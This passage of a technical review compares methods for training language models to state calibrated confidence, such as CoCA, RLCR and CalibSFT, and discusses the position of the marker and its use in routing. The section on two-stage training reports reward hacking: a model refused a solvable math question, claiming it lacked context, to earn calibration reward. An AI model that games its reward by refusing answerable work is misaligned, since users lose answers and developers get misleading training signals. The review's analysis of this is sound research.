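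On math, the probe has a much higher average AUROC than CoCA, but the gap depends heavily on two tiny test sets. The average weights four test sets equally, and two of them are AIME competitions with 30 questions each. On AIME 2025, CoCA answered one question correctly, so its AUROC of 0.40 depends on that single answer, while the probe scored 1.00 with three correct answers. On the two larger sets, the probe did better on GSM8K (0.75 against 0.65) and CoCA did slightly better on MATH-500 (0.84 against 0.82). The probe therefore probably has an advantage on easy math, but a much smaller one than the averages suggest. Li and colleagues warn that results on the small, hard sets vary between training runs.

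The next table shows ECE before and after CoCA for the other models and training data.

| Model and training data | Math | Code | Factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, math | 0.77 → 0.09 | 0.41 → 0.09 | 0.72 → 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, math | 0.54 → 0.09 | 0.30 → 0.28 | 0.66 → 0.14 |
| Llama3-8B, math | 0.63 → 0.07 | 0.75 → 0.16 | 0.47 → 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, code | 0.52 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.09 | 0.58 → 0.15 |

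The exception is the 3B model on code, where two opposite changes nearly cancel. Its ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.16 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, but rose from 0.27 to 0.39 on HumanEval, another programming set. The model solved 73% of the HumanEval problems, so at least part of the error after training is underconfidence, a different kind of miscalibration from before.

CoCA was slightly less accurate than accuracy-only RL in most cases. With the 7B model, it scored 47.9% on math, compared with 50.2% for accuracy-only RL, and 28.9% on factual questions, compared with 31.4%. Both methods scored 76.6% on code. The math difference comes from four AIME questions, and CoCA scored 4.8 points higher on MATH-500. The evidence for a factual loss is stronger, because CoCA scored 53.9% on the large TriviaQA set, compared with 59.1% for accuracy-only RL and 57.0% for the untrained model.

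The 1.5B model lost far more accuracy on code, solving 38% of HumanEval with CoCA against 57% with accuracy-only RL. But the accuracy-only model also fell to 36% when it had to state its confidence, so the drop may come from the reply format rather than the confidence reward.

### RLCR and other answer-first methods

Damani and colleagues use a single reward for the whole reply. Their method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), has the model reason, answer, analyze its uncertainty and then state a confidence q. With y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is:

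R = y − (q − y)²

It isn't obvious that this reward is safe, because a model could earn a perfect confidence score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The expected reward rules this out. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]
= p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is correct. That maximum is p², which rises with p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

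The proof works for the Brier score but not for every proper scoring rule. With a logarithmic penalty, the best expected reward for an answer with p = 0.5 is 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, gets 0, so the model would get a higher reward by deliberately answering wrongly. The same is true whenever the answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that the scoring rule has to be bounded, as the Brier score is, for the accuracy reward to outweigh this incentive.

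The RLCR paper compares the method with accuracy-only RL by training the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of them. Accuracy-only RL gave 63.0% accuracy, an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. A separate classifier the same size as the model came close to RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, but it requires running two large models. On math, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. On six question sets unrelated to HotpotQA, the average ECE was 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 with accuracy-only RL and 0.40 before training.

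Li and colleagues trained RLCR and CoCA on the same math data to compare them. They also tested majority voting, which samples many answers and uses the share that agree as the confidence. "Tokens" is the average number of tokens the model writes before its confidence is available. The CoCA results differ a little from those above because this comparison used half as much training.

| Method | Math AUROC | Math tokens | Code AUROC | Code tokens | Factual AUROC | Factual tokens |
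|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0.80 | 9,549 | 0.69 | 1,996 | 0.75 | 1,685 |
| RLCR | 0.85 | 840 | 0.67 | 209 | 0.67 | 122 |
| CoCA | 0.73 | 10 | 0.74 | 10 | 0.70 | 10 |

Li and colleagues call the differences in AUROC small, but RLCR led by 0.12 on their math averages, about as much as CoCA had gained over the untrained model. The claim is more reasonable without the AIME sets. On GSM8K both methods scored 0.66, and on MATH-500 RLCR led by 0.91 to 0.86. CoCA's lead on code comes entirely from MBPP (0.73 against 0.59). These results suggest that stating confidence after the answer improved AUROC on harder math and made little consistent difference elsewhere, while the reduction in tokens was large everywhere.

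### When the model learns to refuse

RLCR and CoCA both reward accuracy and calibration at the same time. Li and colleagues also tried training for them in sequence, with one pass through the data for accuracy and a second for confidence alone. In the second stage the confidence reward rose, but the replies became much shorter. When asked to find x given that the vectors (2, 1) and (x, −1) are parallel, the model gave a confidence of 0.003 and wrote, "I need more context and information to provide a proper answer," even though the question gives enough information to find that x is −2.

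This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the developer didn't intend. A model that always refuses has a success rate of zero, so stating a confidence near zero is almost perfectly accurate. If it tries to answer instead, it has to estimate an intermediate success rate, and even its best estimate incurs the p(1 − p)/G penalty for sampling noise.

A feedback loop could explain how training reached this point. On hard questions, low confidence earns the higher reward. If refusals tend to follow low confidence and the reward applies to the whole reply, GRPO makes those refusals more likely too. The success rate then falls, which makes low confidence even more accurate.

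Training in two stages doesn't always fail like this. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests ReDoubt, which stops optimizing the reasoning before it trains the confidence. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on math was 64.2% after the first stage and 65.6% after the second. ReDoubt also has the model state its confidence after the answer, when the answer is already fixed. A confidence prefix comes before the answer, so accuracy has to be protected in some other way, such as by continuing to reward it.

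### Separate rewards or one sum

Joint training can still add the two rewards together and apply the sum to every token. In the group of eight replies above, this would hide the signal about confidence. The average advantage would be +0.55 for the reply that states 0.2, +0.24 for those that state 0.9 and −0.50 for those that state 0.6. The model would become less likely to write 0.6, the most accurate number, because two of the three answers after it happened to be wrong. This noise averages out over many groups, but the differences between the confidence rewards are small compared with it.

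Li and colleagues tested both versions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, again with the shorter training.

| Test questions | AUROC, segmented | AUROC, summed | ECE, segmented | ECE, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, four sets | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K only | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| MATH-500 only | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Code, two sets | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Factual, two sets | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

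The summed reward looks slightly better on math only because of the AIME sets. On GSM8K its AUROC is 0.50, so the confidence does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, although its ECE is as good as with segmented rewards. The summed version also had higher math accuracy, 52.8% against 49.9%, but three AIME questions account for most of the difference. Overall, the results favor segmented rewards, with the largest benefit on code.

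Finlay and colleagues saw the same problem in larger models. They used a simplified version of CoCA, with one summed reward, to train two Cohere models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. On math questions, the larger model had an excellent ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508. It gave every question nearly the same confidence, close to its overall accuracy of 83%. The smaller model's confidence still partly separated correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.681.

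Their explanation is that a reward influences GRPO only as much as it varies within a group. All the replies to a question share one target, so if their stated confidences are similar, their confidence rewards are too. Correctness varies much more, so the accuracy reward dominates the combined reward. Their method, CALIBER, therefore starts by training only the prefix (for 400 steps with the smaller model and 100 with the larger one) until the model states a wide range of confidences. It then adds the accuracy reward and a second confidence after the answer. The final accuracy was within two points of accuracy-only RL. Their main results score the second confidence, so they don't show how good the prefix became.

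### What to teach before reinforcement learning

Segmented rewards remove the noise from the answers, but they can't help if every reply in a group states the same confidence. Wang and colleagues found that models usually start out close to this. They sampled ten replies per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

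RL can only reward numbers that the model writes, so the more overconfident a model is, the more slowly it learns to state lower confidence. If a model states 0.2 in 2% of its replies, about 85% of groups of eight replies never include 0.2. The average update is also small. Under a Brier reward, the expected gradient for a number is the probability that the model writes it, multiplied by the difference between its reward and the model's average reward. Suppose the true success rate is 0.2 and the model writes only 0.9 or 0.2. The gradient for 0.2 is 0.12 if the model writes it half the time, but 0.01 if it writes it 2% of the time.

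SFT before RL can supply the missing numbers, but the content of the training examples matters. Damani and colleagues used 500 SFT examples in which another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the uncertainty analysis. This gave the best calibration in their math experiments, but accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped significantly, possibly because the model lost other abilities during SFT.

Wang and colleagues' method, CalibSFT, uses the model's own replies:

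1. Sample 50 replies per question and grade them.
2. Set the confidence target to the average of the question's success rate and the reply's own result (1 or 0). On a question with a success rate of 0.6, correct replies get 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3.
3. Select the same number of replies for every target value, because 61% of the original targets are exactly 0 or 1.
4. Train the confidence on all the replies, but the reasoning and answer only on the correct ones, as Self-REF does with its mask.

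The table shows averages for Qwen3-8B on eight math sets and eight sets of other questions. In these experiments, the confidence came after the answer for every method, including CoCA, so the results test CoCA's rewards but not its confidence-first format.

| Training | Math AUROC | Math ECE | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
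| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| CoCA | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| CalibSFT, then CoCA | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

The additional CalibSFT stage helped all five RL methods in the study, and average accuracy rose by more than one point. It also made the stated confidences more varied. On math, the three most common values made up 68% of them with RLCR alone, compared with 21% after CalibSFT. The models with CalibSFT received more training, which may account for some of the gain. RLCR also improved AUROC considerably without CalibSFT, so a narrow starting range slows RL but doesn't prevent it from working.

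SFT alone reduced discrimination on the non-math questions, and selecting equal numbers of examples for each target distorted the confidence in the same way as class weights do. On GSM8K, the model answered 95% of the questions correctly, but its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31, mostly because its confidence had become too low. RLCR then brought the ECE back to 0.03. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead encourages varied confidence numbers during RL itself, with no additional training stage.

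To use CalibSFT for a confidence prefix, a developer should replace the mixed targets (0.8 and 0.3 in the example) with the success rate of 0.6, because the prefix comes before the reply's own result. CalibSFT's other steps could stay the same.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high", with cutoffs at 1/3 and 2/3. With RLCR, AUROC on math was 0.74 for the words and 0.82 for numbers with two decimals. When CalibSFT came before RLCR, the scores were 0.80 and 0.86. ECE was also worse with words, partly because "high" counted as 0.75, which is too low for a set where 95% of answers are correct. The loss of AUROC is harder to avoid, since three levels leave many right and wrong answers tied. Training the model on numbers and converting them to phrases only for display would keep the finer ranking available to software.

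## What is gained and lost by stating confidence before the answer?

A confidence prefix is based only on the question, so its usefulness depends on how well the model's chance of success can be predicted from the question alone, and on how much seeing the finished answer would improve that prediction.

### Signals available before the answer

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict from a question the probability that they would answer it correctly, called P(IK). For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, their 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Putting a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised P(IK) to 78% with no further training. Relevant articles also raised the average P(IK) on TriviaQA questions, and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the facts are easier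 to find in them. P(IK) therefore seems to depend on both the information available to the model and the wording of the question. But an average increase doesn't prove that P(IK) rose most on the questions where the article helped most.

Other researchers read the signal directly from the hidden states. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of models from three open families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, after each model had read a question but before it wrote anything. They trained linear probes on trivia questions to predict whether the coming answer would be correct. The probes worked on new trivia questions and on other sets of knowledge questions, and they predicted success better than the models' stated confidence did. The hidden states therefore contained information that was missing from the stated confidence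 of these models, which had not been trained to state it. Training a model to state its confidence before it answers is an attempt to include that information in the statement.

A third approach needs no training. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked each model to reply "Yes" or "No" to whether it could answer a question accurately. Their method, Internal Confidence, works as follows:

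1. The model reads the question and the instruction once, without writing a reply.
2. Software calculates the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" from the hidden state at every layer, for the last several tokens of the prompt.
3. It takes a weighted average of these probabilities, with the largest weights on the last layer and the last token.

Chen and colleagues counted a question as answerable if the model's greedy answer was correct. The table shows how well Internal Confidence separated answerable questions from the rest.

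| Model | TriviaQA AUROC | SciQ AUROC | GSM8K AUROC | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

These scores are above chance but low, and better discrimination didn't always come with better calibration. For Qwen on TriviaQA, Internal Confidence had a higher AUROC than an unweighted average of the same probabilities (0.72 against 0.67) but a worse ECE (0.27 against 0.04).

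Some of the signal may also have little to do with self-assessment. Chen and colleagues adapted predictive entropy, which measures how spread out a model's token predictions are, to use only the question. On GSM8K it scored about the same as Internal Confidence for Qwen (0.66 against 0.67) and clearly higher for Phi (0.64 against 0.54). Such a measure might give an unusually worded question a low score whether or not the model can solve it.

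In the one comparison with full timings, Qwen on GSM8K, the best method that examines a finished answer had only a small lead over Internal Confidence. That method, which uses the probability of the whole answer, had an AUROC of 0.685 and took 25.1 seconds per question, while Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.668 and took 0.3 seconds. Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers, had an AUROC of only 0.60 and took 152 seconds. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Internal Confidence, their method, still lags behind answer-level approaches.

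### Where the confidence stated after an answer comes from

A signal in the hidden states before the answer may still play no part in the confidence that a model states later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by changing a model's hidden states as it ran. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. They gave Gemma a question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence phrases. Its choices had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71.

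The researchers compared three positions in the text: the last token before the answer, the line break just after the answer, and the colon after which Gemma writes its confidence. They changed the hidden states in several ways:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the average hidden state of 25 low-confidence replies from that of 25 high-confidence ones and added the difference, or its reverse, to the hidden state at one position. At the line break and the final colon, this raised or lowered the stated confidence.
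- **Patching.** They replaced the answer's token embeddings with averages, which reduced Gemma's stated confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original hidden state at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence.
- **Swapping.** They replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a different question. A state from a low-confidence reply lowered the confidence of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it.

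Steering, patching, and replacing the hidden state with an average all had no effect at the last token before the answer. A linear model explained about 20% of the variation in stated confidence from the hidden state there, compared with about 75% at the line break. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma evaluates the answer as it finishes writing it, stores the result just after the answer, and retrieves it when prompted for its confidence. Experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B also pointed to the position just after the answer.

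The study doesn't show that confidence stated before the answer would be uninformative, because the prompt always asked for it afterward, when Gemma could use a better signal than the earlier one. The 20% figure measures how well the early hidden state predicts Gemma's later confidence, which is only a moderate guide to whether the answer is correct. The early state could predict correctness better or worse than the figure suggests.

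A model that can judge its finished answers may not be able to judge them as well in a prefix, before it has written them. Developers have to train it to use information for this purpose at a point where it normally doesn't. But waiting until after the answer to state confidence can introduce a bias. Kumaran and colleagues cite evidence that language models become more confident in an answer simply because they have chosen it, and a prefix comes before that choice.

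### How much the answer adds

When a model samples its answers, randomness limits how well a confidence stated beforehand can predict whether the answer will be correct. On the Suez question, where the model's expected accuracy is 0.6, the best confidence it could state beforehand has an expected Brier score of 0.24, while a perfect judge of the finished answer would score 0.

Real models are not perfect judges. Let a be the confidence of a calibrated judge that sees the answer. Its expected Brier score on a question with expected accuracy q is:

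q(1 − q) − Var(a)

Var(a) is the variance of the judge's confidence across the model's answers to the same question. Suppose the judge gives half of the answers a confidence of 0.8 and the other half 0.4. The average is still 0.6, the variance is 0.04, and the Brier score improves from 0.24 to only 0.20. Seeing the answer helps only as far as the judge can tell the model's good answers to a question from its bad ones.

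The gap also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a third of the questions have an expected accuracy of 0.95, a third 0.5 and a third 0.05. A constant confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, the best prefix has 0.115, and a perfect judge has 0. The prefix can achieve more than half of the possible improvement because most of the variation is between questions. If every question had an expected accuracy of 0.5, a prefix could achieve none of it.

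Greedy decoding removes this limit, because the question and the model's weights already determine whether the answer will be correct. In principle, a prefix could then be as accurate as a marker placed after the answer. The prefix is still harder to get right, because the model has to work out its answer and judge it before writing the first token. That may be feasible for a date the model can recall in one step, but it is much less likely for a math problem whose solution takes hundreds of tokens.

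The ideal training target also depends on the decoding method. If greedy decoding gives the correct answer to the Suez question, 1869, the ideal prefix is 1, and a prefix trained on the sampled success rate of 0.6 would be too low.

Measurements of prompted models fit this account. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence that open and closed models state before and after answering, on 1,800 questions in each subject area. Confidence stated after the answer was nearly always better calibrated and more predictive of correctness. The improvement was generally modest, and largest in math. The earlier comparison of CoCA's prefix with RLCR's answer-first marker showed a similar pattern. RLCR did better on harder math, and neither method was consistently better elsewhere.

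### Fine-tuning with the marker before, inside and after the answer

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024), in *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, made the most direct comparison of positions in supervised training. They used Google's Gemini 1.0 in two sizes, small and medium, each in a pre-trained version and an instruction-tuned one. They built the training data in five steps:

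1. Sample four answers to each question.
2. Show each answer to the same model and ask whether it is true or false. The confidence is the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of both words.
3. Correct these confidences with isotonic regression, which adjusts the values to match observed accuracy while keeping their order. This used 2,000 held-out questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from AmbigQA, another set of factual questions.
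4. Convert each confidence into a phrase. For example, "very good chance" or "likely" covers 0.75 to 0.86, "chances are about even" covers 0.40 to 0.62, and "I doubt" or "unlikely" covers 0.18 to 0.39.
5. Put the phrase before the answer, after it, or inside it. For the last version, a prompted model rewrote the answer as a sentence such as "It is certainly tears."

Chaudhry and colleagues limited the number of examples at each confidence level, which left about 4,000 to 12,600 examples for each model and dataset. They excluded TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, because the models judged their own answers to it poorly even after the correction. Keeping or removing wrong answers made no significant difference to the results.

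Models that put the confidence phrase after the answer had the lowest calibration error on 7,993 test questions from TriviaQA and 898 from AmbigQA. Their phrases were well calibrated at both model sizes, with or without instruction tuning. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that putting the phrase before or inside the answer changes which answer the model samples, which makes calibration harder to learn.

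Another explanation is that each phrase in the training targets describes one particular answer, but a prefix comes before the model has written that answer. Suppose the model judges 1869 to be 80% likely and 1859 to be 30% likely. If six of ten training examples for the Suez question answer 1869 and four answer 1859, six will start with "very good chance" and four with "unlikely". The model can't tell from the question alone which phrase to write.

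In theory, the model could still be calibrated by choosing the phrase first and then an answer to match. It would write "very good chance" in 60% of its replies, always followed by 1869, and "unlikely" in the other 40%, always followed by 1859. But it would then give a doubtful answer because it had just written a doubtful phrase. If it chose the answer without regard to the phrase, answers after either phrase would be correct 60% of the time. Stated confidence would be 0.2 too high after "very good chance" and 0.3 too low after "unlikely", for an ECE of 0.24.

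A target based on the question would remove this conflict. All ten examples would start with "chances are about even", because the average confidence is 0.6. Chaudhry and colleagues could have calculated such a target by averaging the confidence of their four samples, but they didn't test one. Their results are good evidence against training a prefix on judgments of individual answers, but they don't show how a prefix trained on expected accuracy, like CoCA's, would compare.

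### How a prefix changes the answer

The wording of a prefix can affect accuracy even if the marker is well calibrated. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, measured this effect in models with no special training. They added 50 expressions, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", to the same trivia questions and let the model complete the sentence. They used 200 questions from each of three trivia sets and 53 about capital cities.

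GPT-3 (davinci) answered 47% of the questions correctly after expressions of uncertainty, but 40% after expressions of certainty. On TriviaQA, its accuracy was 63% with no added expression and fell to 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's" and to 42% after "I'm certain it's". A few expressions increased accuracy, including "Online says it's", which raised it to 66%.

Hedges such as "It could be" also led to higher accuracy than boosters such as "Undoubtedly" in five of six models.

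| Model | After boosters | After hedges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 58.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.3% | 82.2% |

Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the loss to verbs such as "realize" and "know", which presuppose that what follows is true. "We realize it's" reduced GPT-3's accuracy on capital cities to 14%, while many other expressions gave 100%. They also found that, in a popular training dataset, expressions of uncertainty tend to appear in answers on question-and-answer websites, while expressions of certainty tend to appear in the questions. The models may therefore have been imitating the kind of text where each expression usually appears.

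In these experiments, the researchers chose the expression regardless of whether the model knew the answer. A model trained to state its confidence writes "I'm certain" mainly on easy questions, so its accuracy after that phrase should be high. The phrase could still cause a few errors that the model would otherwise avoid. A developer could measure this by starting the trained model's answers to the same questions with each prefix and comparing the results. Such effects are another reason to consider new special tokens instead of familiar phrases.

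Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, studied how training on confidence affects answers that involve reasoning. They sampled ten solutions to each problem in a subset of the GSM8K training set and used the share that were correct as the confidence target. They computed the loss only on the confidence tokens. In the main version of their method, the model reasons, answers and then states its confidence.

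Training changed the reasoning even though the loss did not include it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average response on GSM8K grew from 227 to 289 tokens, and the share of responses in which it checked its own work rose from under 1.5% to 20%. The responses with the lowest confidence were the longest. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81, and ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.06. So training a model to put a confidence marker at the end of its reply can change its later answers, even though the marker can't affect the answer it follows.

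Jang and colleagues also trained Llama with the confidence prompt before the reasoning. Its accuracy was lower than the untrained model's at every setting they tried, and it fell sharply when they removed the KL penalty on the reasoning and answers. They suggest that the model became better calibrated at the expense of its reasoning, much as the model in the two-stage version of CoCA did when it learned to refuse.

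This is a warning about training a prefix without protecting accuracy, but the evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model on one set of problems. It is also somewhat unclear what the experiment tested, because the prompt printed for the confidence-first version asks for reasoning, then an answer, then confidence. A different prompt in the paper does ask for confidence before the reasoning.

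*Alignment for Honesty* reports less negative results for short factual answers. Its Confidence-Verb prefixes reduced accuracy in some models but not in others, so a developer needs to test accuracy separately after training.

In a separate comparison, Jang and colleagues had their trained Llama model state its confidence either before or after its reasoning. On GSM8K, confidence matched accuracy about equally well in both positions. The comparison covered only calibration, so confidence stated after the reasoning may still have separated correct answers from wrong ones better.

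### Before, during or after a long chain of reasoning

A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before its final answer, so "before the answer" can mean very different points in the reply.

| Position of the marker | What the model has written so far | Decision the marker can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reasoning | nothing | whether to start, search or use another model |
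| During the reasoning | some of the steps | whether to search or try another approach |
| After the answer | all the steps and the answer | whether to accept the answer |

In an ideal forecast, each additional step can only improve the expected accuracy of the confidence estimate. Consistent with this, Kumaran and colleagues found that Magistral's hidden states predicted its later stated confidence increasingly well as the reasoning went on. By the last reasoning token, they predicted it about as well as the hidden states at the line break after the answer did. A marker late in the reasoning may therefore provide most of the information of one placed after the answer.

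*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues) compares a confidence score after the answer with a marker during the reasoning. Both models were trained with GRPO, and the confidence score uses the same reward as RLCR. On five sets of factual questions, ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.036. The share of wrong answers given a confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 24.5% to 27.4%.

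For the marker during reasoning, the model writes "uncertain" as a tag whenever it doubts a fact. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and whether the tag appeared:

| Final answer | No tag | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2.0 | 0 |

With these rewards, an answer that has a probability p of being correct earns an expected 7p − 2 without the tag and 3.5p with it. The tag is therefore the better choice when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. This calculation assumes that writing the tag doesn't change the answer, and it leaves out a small additional penalty for using the tag more than twice. A developer who wanted warnings only on very doubtful answers would need different rewards.

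After training, the model's first tag appeared at varying points in the response rather than always at the end. Average accuracy on six factual question sets rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Much of this gain may come from better formatting, because the share of responses with the required answer line rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. The share of wrong answers with a tag rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, so about four in ten wrong answers still came without a warning.

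The tag also required larger changes to the model. Guo and colleagues compared the hidden states before and after training at the points where each marker appears. The hidden states hardly changed for the confidence score, but changed progressively in the later layers for the tag. The score could build on a signal the model already had, whereas marking doubtful steps seems to have required a new one. The study didn't test a marker before the reasoning, so it doesn't show which pattern a prefix would follow.

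Both signals helped the system decide when to search for documents. On 500 questions from each of five sets, the model first answered without documents, and the system then decided whether to search and have the model answer again.

| System | Exact-match accuracy | Questions with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, never search | 25.9% | 0% |
| Untrained model, always search | 28.4% | 100% |
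| Untrained model, confidence after the answer | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| Untrained model, tag during reasoning | 20.5% | 3.5% |
| Trained confidence after the answer | 41.6% | 48.1% |
| Trained tag during reasoning | 40.9% | 61.4% |

For the trained tag, a probe on the hidden states near the tag determined whether to search. The two trained systems were about equally accurate, but the one using the confidence score needed fewer searches. Training also changed how the models answer, so the large gains over constant searching don't come only from better timing. A version of the trained model that always searched would be a fairer baseline. The test also didn't measure any benefit from the tag appearing early, because the model completed its first answer in every case.

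### What an early marker makes possible

When a model states its confidence first, software can act on it before the model generates an answer. The software can send the question to a larger model, search for documents, ask the user for more details or stop. In Self-REF's routing system, by contrast, the small model answers every question before it writes its confidence token.

The savings depend on how much compute the first answer takes. Suppose a small model uses 1 unit per answer, a large model uses 10, and the system routes 40% of questions to the large model. With the marker after the answer, the average per question is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5 units. With a prefix that takes negligible compute, it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6 units, or 8% less. But the prefix discriminates less well, and the saving disappears if the system therefore has to route more than about 44% of questions to reach the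 same accuracy.

If the small model reasons at length and its answer costs 5 units, the average cost is 9 units with the marker after the answer and 7 with a prefix. The prefix remains cheaper until the system routes 80% of questions. Early markers therefore save the most when the model reasons at length, although this is also when the finished answer adds the most information. For short factual answers, the saving is small, and the main benefit may be that the reader sees the warning first.

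Chen and colleagues used Internal Confidence scores to make both kinds of decision on TriviaQA. In one system, Phi-3-mini answered from memory when its score was high and used search results when it was low. In the other, it passed low-scoring questions to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In both, some thresholds reduced the number of searches or calls to the larger model without reducing accuracy.

A developer can also correct poorly calibrated numbers before software uses them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, stated confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.16 to 0.27 across the models tested, and isotonic regression fitted on separate questions reduced it to between 0.005 and 0.032. This correction doesn't make the numbers better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, which matters more for routing than calibration does.

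After a search, the model can also state its confidence again with the documents in its prompt. The rise in P(IK) from 18% to 78% on the rodeo question shows how this could work. If the new confidence is still low, the system can search again or stop before the model writes an answer. If the model answers, a second confidence marker after the answer, as in CALIBER, can help the system decide whether to show the answer to the reader.

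## Do trained markers stay calibrated on new questions and tasks?

Software that routes or searches whenever confidence is low needs the prefix to mean the same thing on users' questions as on the developer's test set. The most direct evidence about prefixes comes from CoCA, which was trained only on math but whose ECE also fell on code and factual questions. Most other studies of transfer put the marker inside or after the answer, or use models that weren't trained to produce markers.

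### Learning which topics go with doubt

Suppose a model answers most football questions correctly and most opera questions wrongly. Its training examples will mostly pair football with "I'm certain" and opera with "I'm not sure, but". The model can fit these examples by using an internal signal that it can recall the answer, or by associating football with certainty and opera with doubt. Either method gives good calibration on new questions from the same mix. But a model that relied on the topic would express too much doubt on questions about the ten most famous operas and too little on obscure football questions.

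Some labels encourage a model to base its confidence on the type of question. Lin and colleagues gave every arithmetic question of the same type the same confidence level, so their model only had to learn which level went with each type. Labels based on sampled answers to each question contain more information, but a model can still predict many of them from the question's topic.

*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) studies systems that predict whether a model will make something up. It estimates how much of their success comes from features of the question rather than from the model's awareness of its own knowledge. In many benchmarks, features of the question were strong predictors. When the paper controlled for them, the model's awareness contributed much less than earlier work had reported.

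A developer could test for the shortcut with two models, A and B, that know different things:

1. Label the same questions separately for A and B.
2. Train one copy of A to write a prefix based on A's labels, and another copy based on B's labels.
3. Compare the two copies on new questions that only A or only B can answer.

Ordinary test questions can hide the shortcut almost completely. In this made-up example, A's prefix reflects only how hard a question is for models in general:

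| Who can answer | Questions | A's prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Both models | 200 | certain |
| Only A | 80 | unsure |
| Only B | 120 | unsure |
| Neither | 600 | doubtful |

Across all 1,000 questions, the prefix predicts A's correct answers with an AUROC of 0.98. On the 200 questions that only one model can answer, its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. If A had learned to use its own knowledge, it would express more confidence on the 80 questions that only A can answer than on the 120 that only B can answer, and the copy trained on B's labels would do worse. The two groups of questions should also cover the same topics, because otherwise A could tell them apart by subject.

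No published study appears to have run this test on a written prefix. The closest study is *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), which tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction. A model's replies about language did not predict its own probabilities any better than they predicted those of another model with nearly identical knowledge. These models had no training for the task, though, and the paper cites earlier work in which models showed strong signs of introspection only after fine-tuning.

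### From trivia and math to medicine and law

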